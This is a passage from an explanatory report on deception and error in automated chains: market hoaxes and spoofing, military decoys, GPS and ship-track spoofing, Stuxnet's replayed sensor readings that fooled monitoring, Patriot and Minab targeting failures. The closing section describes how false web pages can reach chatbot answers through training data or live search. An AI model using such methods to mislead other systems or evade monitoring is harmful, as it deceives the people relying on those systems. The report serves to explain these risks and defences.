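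People could have caught the forgery. The Conversation pointed out that the post broke AP style by capitalising "Explosions" and using the president's first name, and that no independent source confirmed it. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message also never appeared on the agency's own news wire. A program could have checked the wire more easily than a person, but the chance to profit from news may last a fraction of a second, so designers have a reason to leave the check out.

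Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 alarming posts from a news agency are true. A firm that trades on each post immediately earns $100,000 on each true one and loses $1 million on the false one, for a total gain of $8.9 million. A firm that waits to confirm each post avoids the loss but earns almost nothing, because the price has already moved. Skipping the check is therefore more profitable for the firm, even though it makes the market as a whole easier to deceive.

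This was plainly an attack, and the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. AP said that the takeover followed repeated attempts to steal its reporters' account details with deceptive e-mails, according to ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account Falsely Said that the White House Had* (2013). In 2016 US prosecutors charged two Syrians who were not in custody, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, and alleged that they had sent the post, CTV News reported. A news agency's Twitter account was a much easier way to spread a lie about the White House than the government's own systems. According to the Department of Justice, the same conspirators had tried since 2011 to break into the computers of the president's executive office and had failed every time.

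The attackers could assume that some program or person would sell on news of an attack on the president, so they did not need a copy of a trading program or any knowledge of how one worked. Less than a year earlier, according to *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), the futurist Jamais Cascio had publicly described much the same sequence, in which hackers planted a story on a major media site and automated accounts repeated it.

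### The Pentagon image, the tariff headline and the tanker

On 22 May 2023 accounts on Twitter spread an image, probably made with AI, that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. US share prices dipped by a few tenths of a per cent and recovered within minutes, after local officials denied the report. Whoever made the image faked it deliberately, but it is not known whether they wanted to move prices. Many of the people who shared it probably believed it was real.

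On 7 April 2025 a false headline pushed share prices up by several per cent. It claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Prices dropped again when the White House denied the report. The headline seems to have been an error, based on a misreading of a television interview. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries. A program that had bought on the false headline and held on would have made money, so profit is poor evidence that a program judged the news correctly.

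In the best-documented case from 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on 10 March, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, that the US Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the strait, so news that ships could use it again would lower the price. The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House said that the navy had not escorted any ship there. At 1:40 p.m. the main US oil contract was at about $81 a barrel, 14 per cent below the previous day's settlement price, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The post did not cause all of that fall, which covers most of a day of war news. In the roughly ten minutes that the post was up, a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in value, according to the Wall Street Journal, as reported by Newswav.

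Wright called the post a "miscommunication in our department" and took responsibility for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). Common Dreams' *Trump Energy Chief Accused of Manipulating Oil Markets With Deleted Post About* (2026) reported that critics accused him of manipulating the market. Proving manipulation would require evidence that someone knew the claim was false and posted it to move the price, so error remains the better-supported description.

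The tanker post would have passed the check that exposed the AP post because it came from the real account of the official responsible for energy. Confirming the sender would have made the post seem more reliable. Only a second source, such as the navy or ship-tracking data, could have revealed the error. Oil also recovered less completely than shares had in 2013. It regained part of the loss after the deletion, according to L'Orient Today's *US energy secretary's post saying US Navy escorted tanker in Strait of* (2026), while NOTUS described prices as struggling to rebound. This is probably because traders in 2013 knew what prices had been before the hoax and had no other reason to change them, whereas nobody could say what the right price of oil was in the middle of a war.

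### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A chain of machines can also go badly wrong when nobody publishes anything false. On 6 May 2010 the Dow lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them within 15 minutes. The US regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staff wrote a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report and adds an analysis of who traded with whom.

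Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

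This rule is based on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If traders exchange 30,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If volume then doubles because a few firms are rapidly trading the same contracts with each other, the program sells 5,400, however far the price has dropped. The volume figure would be accurate, as Pang Juan's count of the stoves was, but it would not mean that there were more buyers.

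Kirilenko and colleagues used records of more than 15,000 accounts to find out who took the other side. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day but held few contracts for long, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. As a group, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower traders with a similar strategy, whom they call market makers, never held more than 1,500. Committed sellers outsold committed buyers by about 34,000 contracts as prices fell, so other traders had to buy most of the difference. Much of it went to traders who bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, and those sales spread the fall to the stock market.

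The high-frequency traders behaved much as usual as prices fell. The statistical relation between their holdings and the price barely changed, whereas the relation for market makers did change. Their usual behaviour still did harm. Shortly before the lowest point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought a little earlier, and prices fell further. Their share of trading dropped from 34 per cent on the preceding days to 29 per cent, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual while adding very little lasting demand.

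By 2:45:28 buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the amount at the start of the day. In the share market, some programs traded against placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Many small investors had left orders to sell automatically if a price dropped below a set level, and the fall triggered these orders together.

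The Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market objected to the official account, saying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of volume while the program was selling, in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). But the program was designed to sell at about that second rate. Volume is also a poor basis for comparison, because most of it came from traders who soon reversed their purchases, whereas the fund company did not plan to buy back what it sold. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the joint report as finding "no one culprit", only a nervous market, scarce buyers and a very large sale.

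The study also can't provide a figure for machine trading as a whole, because it sorted accounts by how they traded, not by whether a person or a program placed the orders. The seller, for example, used a program but belonged to none of the fast groups.

### Sarao's false orders

Five years later US authorities named another contributor, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He had practised order spoofing, which means giving other traders a false picture of supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Spoofing works because the exchange publishes the quantities that traders are offering to buy and sell at ten price levels on either side of the last trade, but not the traders' names. Suppose those levels show 3,000 contracts to buy and 3,000 to sell, and a program predicts a fall whenever sell orders exceed 60 per cent of the total. If a spoofer offers another 2,000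 contracts for sale, the share rises to 62.5 per cent and the program lowers its own price. The spoofer buys from it at the lower price and cancels the 2,000-contract offer. The program read the published figures correctly, and anyone could have accepted the offer while it stood, but the spoofer did not intend to sell.

Sarao's software kept its large sell orders at least three or four price levels away from the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash it ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted these facts in a court order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court also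 found that his sell orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash. They used all the orders that the exchange published, millisecond by millisecond, to test on a range of days whether later prices could be predicted from orders as far from the current price as the spoofing orders were. They found little or no relation, although an expert for the government had concluded that imbalances in such orders have significant effects. They acknowledged that they could not rule out a program that watched those distant orders, because the firms keep their algorithms secret.

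Two other facts count against a large role for Sarao. The false orders left the market at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall began. And the CFTC argued that Sarao had spoofed on the vast majority of about 800 trading days, according to Euromoney's *Regulation*, yet such a crash happened on only one of them, so spoofing alone was clearly not enough to cause it. It may have made a fragile market slightly worse, and the CFTC's finding of successful manipulation on at least 12 days fits small distortions better than a trillion-dollar collapse. Sarao's admission doesn't resolve the question, because it was part of a settlement and a trader cannot know how other firms' programs responded. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still reported only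 that the trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The spoofing was an attack on other traders' decisions, carried out for profit. The fund company's order was neither an attack nor a factual error.

### Looking for states in market records

Investigators can identify a spoofer from market records much more easily than a hostile government. Sarao placed his orders through an account that regulators could trace, although he was not arrested until April 2015. Someone who spreads false news doesn't have to trade. The people behind the AP post left traces in stolen passwords and deceptive e-mails, but nothing in the record of trades on 23 April 2013 would have pointed to Syria.

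Motive is even harder to infer from prices. The hackers' boast, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, mentions Syria and Obama but not the market, so the fall in share prices may have surprised them. The case shows that supporters of a government could briefly move US prices with one sentence, but not that the Syrian government ordered the post or that any state has adopted such a method. An operation that moved prices less would also be hard to detect, because share prices often move by a few tenths of a per cent for no known reason. Most of the recorded cases are lies that people exposed within minutes, so they are weak evidence about lies that lasted longer.

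Finding a cause is hard even with nearly complete records. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that on the day of the flash crash, trade reports for a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the trades as late, and prices started to recover almost at once. Traders may have stopped buying because they could see that their data were unreliable, or the rapid trading may have slowed the reports. Prices would have looked the same if a hostile state had deliberately caused the delay.

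### Halts, price limits and cancelled trades

The flash crash in the E-mini ended after a five-second pause in trading. The exchange's software stopped trading at 2:45:28 because a run of automatic sell orders was about to push the price beyond its permitted range of six index points, or about half a per cent, in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction that set a single opening price. The pause broke the machine-machine link by which each sale had triggered the next, and it gave buyers time to return. It is uncertain how much the pause helped end the crash, because the late trade reports were labelled at about the same time.

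Price limits guard against absurd trades in single shares. After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on a rule to pause trading in a share when its price moved too far. With a 10 per cent limit, for example, Accenture could not have traded below about $35.98 without a pause. But limits set for collapses do not stop deceptions that cause smaller price moves. The AP post moved the Dow by only 1 per cent, far short of the 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 that halts all US share trading.

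Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards. On 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. The exchanges cancelled trades under rules for "clearly erroneous" prices, according to the minutes of the SEC-CFTC (2010) advisory committee. People who sold at bad prices that didn't meet that standard kept their losses, even though the index recovered.

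Prices recovered quickly in 2010 and 2013 mainly because the companies were worth as much as before and other people could profit by buying. Anyone who bought the Dow's shares at the low point on 23 April 2013 and sold them after the recovery made about 1 per cent in three minutes. The White House and AP could also disprove the story almost immediately. Each trader who learned the truth had a reason to buy, and each purchase pushed the price back towards its old level.

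Weapons have no such correction. If the coastal battery fires on an airliner because of a false label, evidence that arrives three minutes later is too late to prevent the deaths. A crew may be able to destroy its own missile in flight, but it would have only seconds to discover the mistake. The battery therefore has to rely on protections that work before launch, such as source checks and an automatic pause when a track changes in an impossible way. A five-second pause barely disrupts an exchange, but it takes more than 5 per cent of the time available against a missile 90 seconds away. An opponent who learned what triggered the pause could also set it off on purpose just before the real attack.

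## Deception and error in weapons, navigation and industrial control

A market can recover from a false report in minutes, but a missile, ship or factory that acts on false information may do irreversible damage. Most known cases come from wars and secret operations, whose records are much less detailed than those of an exchange. Some were deceptions planned by an adversary, while others were unprompted errors by machines and people of the kind an adversary would have wanted.

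### Wooden tanks in Kosovo

In the spring of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces in and around Kosovo for 78 days. Most pilots flew above about 4,500 metres to avoid anti-aircraft fire. From that height, a log on old truck wheels could look like a field gun, and plastic sheeting over a wooden frame could look like a tank. Yugoslav troops set out many such decoys, and NATO used guided weapons against some of them.

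In 1999 the Yugoslav army deceived pilots and analysts through their own cameras. The error arose when these people interpreted the images, and their judgement did not prevent it. Software did little of the interpreting, so the case is weak evidence about automatic classifiers.

The decoys also distorted assessments of the bombing, because a commander who counts a wooden tank as a kill will overestimate the campaign's progress. In June 1999 US officials claimed about 120 destroyed tanks, and in September NATO reduced the number hit to 93. *Newsweek* reported the following year that investigators on the ground had found only 14 wrecks. Decoys explain only part of the gap. The Yugoslav army could also tow damaged tanks away, and two pilots could report hitting the same one.

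Russian theory also covers this use of decoys. Ionov's list of ways to present false information, as Thomas sets it out, includes building mock installations and provoking the enemy into using up forces, equipment and time on retaliation.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine, partly to use up Ukrainian missiles. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so these small, light aircraft return an echo close to that of an armed Shahed drone. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, and a report by the news agency Ukrinform that they made up about 40 per cent. The share probably varies from raid to raid.

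According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Suppose Russia sends 200 drones, of which 100 are decoys costing $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. If Ukraine fires one $500,000 missile at every drone, it spends $50 million on the decoys alone. If it instead uses the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $2,500, it spends $250,000 on the decoys, a quarter of what Russia paid for them. A cheap interceptor can therefore make decoys cost the attacker more than the defender, even if nobody can tell them from the armed drones. Actual costs differ because some interceptors miss and guns or jamming bring down some drones.

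Firing an expensive missile at a possible decoy can be the right decision. Suppose a missile costs $500,000, half of the drones are armed, and each armed drone that gets through does $2 million of damage. Shooting at an unidentified drone then prevents $1 million of damage on average, twice the price of the missile. The crew makes no error by firing, but the decoys raise the cost of stopping each armed drone and may leave the battery without missiles for the next raid.

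The decoys are meant to mislead the program or operator that identifies targets from radar data. Without figures on how often operators recognised a decoy before firing, outsiders cannot tell whether people helped to identify them. Maurin believes that decoys could give an automated classifier a false picture or waste its capacity before it rejects them, but calls both effects hypotheses. A classifier trained on confirmed decoys may learn to recognise them, so a new design could work best the first time the enemy encounters it. Maurin, whose company Fog Defence makes decoys, has a commercial interest in the idea. There is better evidence for the decoys' existence and prices than for their ability to fool a particular machine.

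### The radio call near Pokrovsk

Maurin's false radio call near Pokrovsk is a useful comparison because it deceived people directly, without a classifier in between. The Russians sensibly sent soldiers to check the surprising message, and this showed the watching Ukrainians who held the trench.

The failure occurred at the link between the person who heard the call and whoever ordered the search. An adversary caused it with a deception that exploited human caution. Maurin's unit later used similar calls to pretend that it held some positions while it evacuated survivors from others.

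Machines can reveal themselves in the same way. If the coastal battery switches on a second radar to confirm a suspicious track, an enemy listening for radar signals learns where that radar is. A camera that only receives light doesn't carry this risk.

### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that seems one microsecond late makes its satellite appear 300 metres further away. The real signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and the ordinary civilian GPS signal contains nothing that proves where it came from. A nearby transmitter can therefore overpower it with an imitation, which is called signal spoofing. Jamming instead masks the signal with noise, so that the receiver reports no position.

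Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin carried out two early field trials. In June 2012 they used false signals to bring down a small helicopter drone at a test range in New Mexico. No person stood between the receiver and the autopilot, so the error passed straight to the controls.

A year later, with the owner's permission, the team steered a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. False signals made the yacht appear to drift slowly to one side. Each time the crew corrected for the drift, they took the yacht further from its intended course, until it was following a parallel line hundreds of metres away. No alarm sounded. A false drift of half a metre per second resembles an ordinary one-knot current, but over 20 minutes it adds up to 600 metres. The deception took effect at the link between machine and human, where the crew received the false position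 and responded with sensible corrections that moved the yacht off course.

Crews are more likely to notice a crude deception. In June 2017 a ship's captain in the Black Sea reported that the GPS receiver showed the vessel at an airport, and at least 20 other ships nearby had similar trouble. In 2019 the research group C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing, affecting 1,311 civilian ships, in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria since early 2016. Many occurred near Russian officials or military sites. The senders were probably trying to keep drones away rather than mislead ships, and most of the errors did no harm because captains could look out of the window and see that the position was wrong.

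Aircraft crews have less to look at, especially at night. OPSGROUP, an association of people who plan and fly international flights, reported that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August. A false position can trigger a terrain warning to climb when there is no high ground nearby. Pilots who hear such warnings repeatedly may understandably begin to ignore them, and may then ignore a real one. An opponent could cause the same loss of trust at the battery with repeated false alarms, but in aircraft it may be a side effect of an attack on something else.

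Two shipping accidents in 2025 show how hard it is to prove that interference caused a particular accident. In May, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and the maritime analysis company Windward linked the grounding to GPS interference. In June, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Front Eagle's broadcasts had placed it on land in Iran two days earlier, and hundreds of ships in the region were reporting interference. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference could have contributed to such a misjudgement, since a crew without a reliable position is more likely to make one, but crews also misjudge without it.

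### False ship tracks

Spoofing a satellite signal causes a ship's receiver to calculate the wrong position, while a false track in the Automatic Identification System (AIS) misleads everyone else about where the ship is. AIS does not verify who sent a message, and tracking websites collect the messages automatically.

In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea, but live webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa all night. Bjorn Bergman, a researcher who analyses ship-tracking data, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from more than a dozen countries. He used satellite images to confirm that some of the ships had been elsewhere.

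The false ship tracks passed from message to database to website over machine-to-machine links, and people detected them by checking images from a separate source. The tracks imitated real voyages so closely that someone evidently made them on purpose, but nobody has established who did it or why. A false approach to Sevastopol could have served as a pretext for a military response, as propaganda, or as a test of whether anyone would notice. No decision is known to have changed because of the tracks.

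### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security companies discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separates uranium in centrifuges, which have tall rotors that spin at very high speed. Stuxnet took over the small industrial computers, called controllers, that manage the rotors and valves. One version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. Another ran the rotors too fast for a short time and then, weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop.

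Ralph Langner, a German industrial security specialist who analyzed the code, found that the valve version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During the attack it replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the monitoring software received normal values. When the other version changed the rotors' speed, the screens kept showing the old speed because the controller had stopped updating the value.

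Stuxnet's false commands damaged the equipment, while its replayed readings stopped people and safety software from intervening. It was therefore sabotage protected by a semantic attack, since the plant appeared to be working normally while its instruments gave false readings. The worm corrupted the machine-machine link from the controller to the monitoring system, and then the machine-human link from the screen to the operator. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

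Operators could not help while they trusted the screens. Langner noted that anyone in the centrifuge hall without ear protection might have heard the rotors change speed, which would have been evidence that hadn't passed through a controller. Engineers at Natanz also had an innocent explanation for the broken machines, because that type of centrifuge often failed anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010. The timing fits Stuxnet, but the estimate depends on inspectors' counts and can't separate sabotage from ordinary breakdowns.

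### Patriot batteries in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although nobody had deceived their crews. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado sent no valid reply to the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no communications link to show them what other units were seeing.

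The error began at the machine-machine link between the radar and the classification software. It then passed to people who could have stopped it, but they had little evidence against it and thought they were under attack. A missing reply felt like confirmation to them, although it gave them no information.

On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the accidents, the system had produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer told the crew to ready the launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready, although the officer had not intended to order a launch. Horowitz and Kahn's point about the habit of defaulting to automatic settings applies more clearly here than to the Tornado.

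These accidents were rare events among very many observations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that about 60 Patriot units had operated beneath some 41,000 aircraft sorties, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million leads to a wrong engagement, three million observations will produce three on average. At that rate, a test with 10,000 observations would have a 99 per cent chance of producing no wrong engagements.

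An enemy that learned which flight path the software mistook for a missile's could try to make friendly aircraft or decoys follow it, but these accidents don't show that Iraq could have done so.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, correctly told the military leadership that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as the flames of rising missiles.

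The fault lay in the machine-machine link between the sensors and the warning software, and no adversary caused it. The next link was a person, Petrov, who stopped the error. He later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He expected an American first strike to use hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars, which detect missiles by a different method, had not reported any, although they could see a missile only after it rose above the horizon.

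Petrov used information that was not available to the warning software, and he was also lucky. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The same suspicion of a new system could have led an officer to dismiss a real attack. Petrov was also not the only safeguard, since a launch would have required decisions by his superiors, who might also have waited for radar confirmation. The common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence, most of which is Petrov's own recollection.

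An operator's experience protects less well against an attacker who has studied it than against an accidental false alarm. Petrov expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. A state that knew this could have simulated hundreds of launches to provoke a response, or might have begun a real attack with five missiles so that the warning would be dismissed.

### The school in Minab

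On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen). Within two weeks of the strike, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials as saying that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

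The school site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Walls and separate entrances later divided the school from the base, and satellite images from years before the strike showed a playground and sports markings. Some US analysts noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg report on the inquiry cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, then used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to an anonymous source quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

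The chain also included the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven is said to have adopted the database's wrong classification of the building, which would mean that the false record passed from one machine to another without a check.

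The Pentagon's platform for developing targets apparently did warn people to verify old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts from CNN's reporting. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. On that account, the decisive failure was at a machine-human link, where people did harm by overriding correct warnings. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias in the experiments, where people followed wrong advice, although the commanders may have trusted Maven's target list while dismissing the warnings about its contents.

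Officials familiar with the inquiry also told Bloomberg that investigators had listed heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among the causes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had divided the work evenly and done it all that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The actual time per target is unknown, because planners prepare many targets before a war starts. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that prioritizing speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that a target isn't civilian.

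Investigators also found that stale satellite imagery had contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven may have processed the information it received correctly, so its role in the strike is not by itself evidence of a software fault. But a system that ranks targets without prominently showing the age of its data could contribute to an error even when it works as designed. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data and commanders in blaming the software, so a statement from either would need independent confirmation.

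Errors of this kind can happen without AI. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said that planners had picked the wrong building and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its former address. The Pentagon has not released the facts needed to judge whether Maven made the Minab error more likely than older methods would have. These include what the system displayed, who saw the alerts and how long anyone examined the target.

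The official inquiry could answer those questions. Its first report reached Central Command in April, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, even while other officers were still planning strikes on Iran. By early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the full review of imagery and intelligence that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that its delay reflected failures going back years. President Trump has said he doubts a conclusive report is possible.

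No source has offered evidence that Iran planted the false record. An adversary that wanted to cause such a strike would need to alter or exploit the database and rely on nobody checking it. The reported failures suggest that checks were weak in February 2026, but not that Iran had access to the database.

### Which cases become public

An attacker who has deceived a machine usually wants to keep the method secret so it can be reused, and the victim may not want to reveal that it worked. Outsiders learned about the Stuxnet worm because it spread beyond the Natanz plant and companies could study copies of it. If it had stayed inside the plant, it might have remained unknown, and the broken centrifuges might have been blamed on bad workmanship.

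Governments also make claims that nobody can check. In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured US RQ-170 surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said that false GPS signals had made it land. US officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government published the data needed to determine which account was right, so the capture is not reliable evidence that someone has spoofed a military drone. The Red commander's account of the Zhurihe exercise has a similar weakness because he was explaining his own victory.

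Accidents and deceptions also become famous for their outcomes. People remember Petrov because the alarm was false and he rejected it. An operator who correctly believes a warning, or a program that rejects a faulty sensor reading, rarely makes the news. To compare people with machines fairly, researchers would need records of every alarm at Petrov's command centre and every Patriot engagement, routine or not. The famous cases can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they are a poor guide to how often people help or do harm.

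The most thoroughly documented deceptions tend to be those whose targets had consented, as in Humphreys's trials, or those that left physical remains for investigators to inspect. A false position that delayed a supply ship by an hour, or a decoy that made a commander hesitate, would leave little evidence.

### Authenticated signals

A receiver can reject many forged signals if each genuine signal carries proof of its origin. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered such proof to civilian users as a regular service since July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated from a secret key, and the system releases the key only afterwards. The receiver then checks that the key produces the code it stored. A forger would need the key before its release to calculate a matching code.

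Authentication protects the content of a navigation signal better than its timing. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it slightly late, with its codes intact. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance. Receivers therefore also need an accurate clock or another way to detect late signals.

Authentication can also identify friends more reliably than enemies. A valid coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may mean only that the transponder is broken, as it probably was on the Tornado. At Natanz, signed readings would have helped only if the sensors had signed them. Stuxnet had taken over the controller, so any signature added there would have marked the false values as authentic. A signature could not have exposed the outdated record of the Minab school either, because the record was by all accounts genuine.

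### Independent kinds of sensor

As the example of three radars showed, sensors that share an error will give the same false value. It is harder to deceive several sensors at once if they work on different physical principles. For example, GPS spoofing does not change a ship's depth readings or the radar echoes from the coast, so the crew can check the satellite position against these and against the distance and direction the ship has sailed.

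Suppose that a wooden tank fools an ordinary camera 80 per cent of the time, radar 50 per cent and a thermal camera 30 per cent, and that the three make their errors independently. If a pilot may fire only when all three identify a tank, the decoy succeeds 12 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). But if each sensor recognises a real tank 90 per cent of the time, all three do so in only 73 per cent of cases (0.9³), so more than a quarter of real tanks escape. Missing that many targets is usually acceptable when a wrong shot would kill civilians, but it may not be when the target is a missile flying towards the battery.

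Deceivers adapt by imitating more kinds of signal. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes combining physical decoys, which mislead people studying images, with transmitters that copy the signals of real targets. Soldiers need both because an opponent may locate a unit by its radio emissions and also watch it with satellites and thermal cameras on drones (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A decoy that has to radiate heat, move like a truck and answer on the radio may cost as much as a real truck, and its builders can make a mistake in each signal they add.

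Checks on target data also have to use independent sources of information. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A program that compares a target record with a recent satellite image could detect a playground missing from the database. A program that compares the record with other files copied from the same database would miss the omission because the copies share it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that protect civilians, and so don't get them. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described Palantir as focusing on civilian protection.

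### Time to check

A second sensor helps only if a person or program can check it before acting. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the coastal battery has 90 seconds against a fast missile. With so little time, the comparison has to be automatic, and the designers have to decide in advance what the system does when the sensors disagree. An attacker who corrupts one source can provoke a wrong shot if the system is set to fire, or protect a real missile if it is set to hold fire. The right setting depends on what is at risk, and a crew defending a ship at sea might choose differently from one beneath an airline route.

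Commanders can sometimes gain time by doing more of the checking before an engagement. They can publish safe corridors for friendly aircraft, test transponders before take-off and give isolated batteries a working link to their neighbours. Any of these measures might have saved the Tornado without requiring the crew that shot it down to decide faster.

Fixed targets allow much more time for checking. The Revolutionary Guard's sailors could have left their base once the war began, so a delay that day might have made the attack less effective. But the school had stood behind its own walls for years, and an analyst could have compared the record with a current image at any time before the first missile launch.

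## Attempts to mislead chatbots and AI agents in public use

The outdated record of the Minab school was in a military database, but public AI services get much of their information from the open web, where anyone can publish. A falsehood posted there can influence a decision if a chatbot repeats it to a voter, an employer or an intelligence analyst, or if an AI agent acts on it without checking with a person.

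### From a web page to an answer

False claims on a web page can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training data or a live search. The training route is slow because the claims must pass the developers' filters and have no effect until the developers release a new model, perhaps months later. A live search can find the page within hours.

Neither route requires many human readers. Suppose a page has 1,000 visitors a month, and a chatbot answers 10 million questions a month about the war in Ukraine. If the chatbot uses the page in one answer in 1,000, the page's claim reaches up to 10,000 people a month, none of whom has to visit the site. They also read the claim in the words of a service they may trust. Publishing many versions of the page increases the chance that a search will match one of them to the wording of a question.

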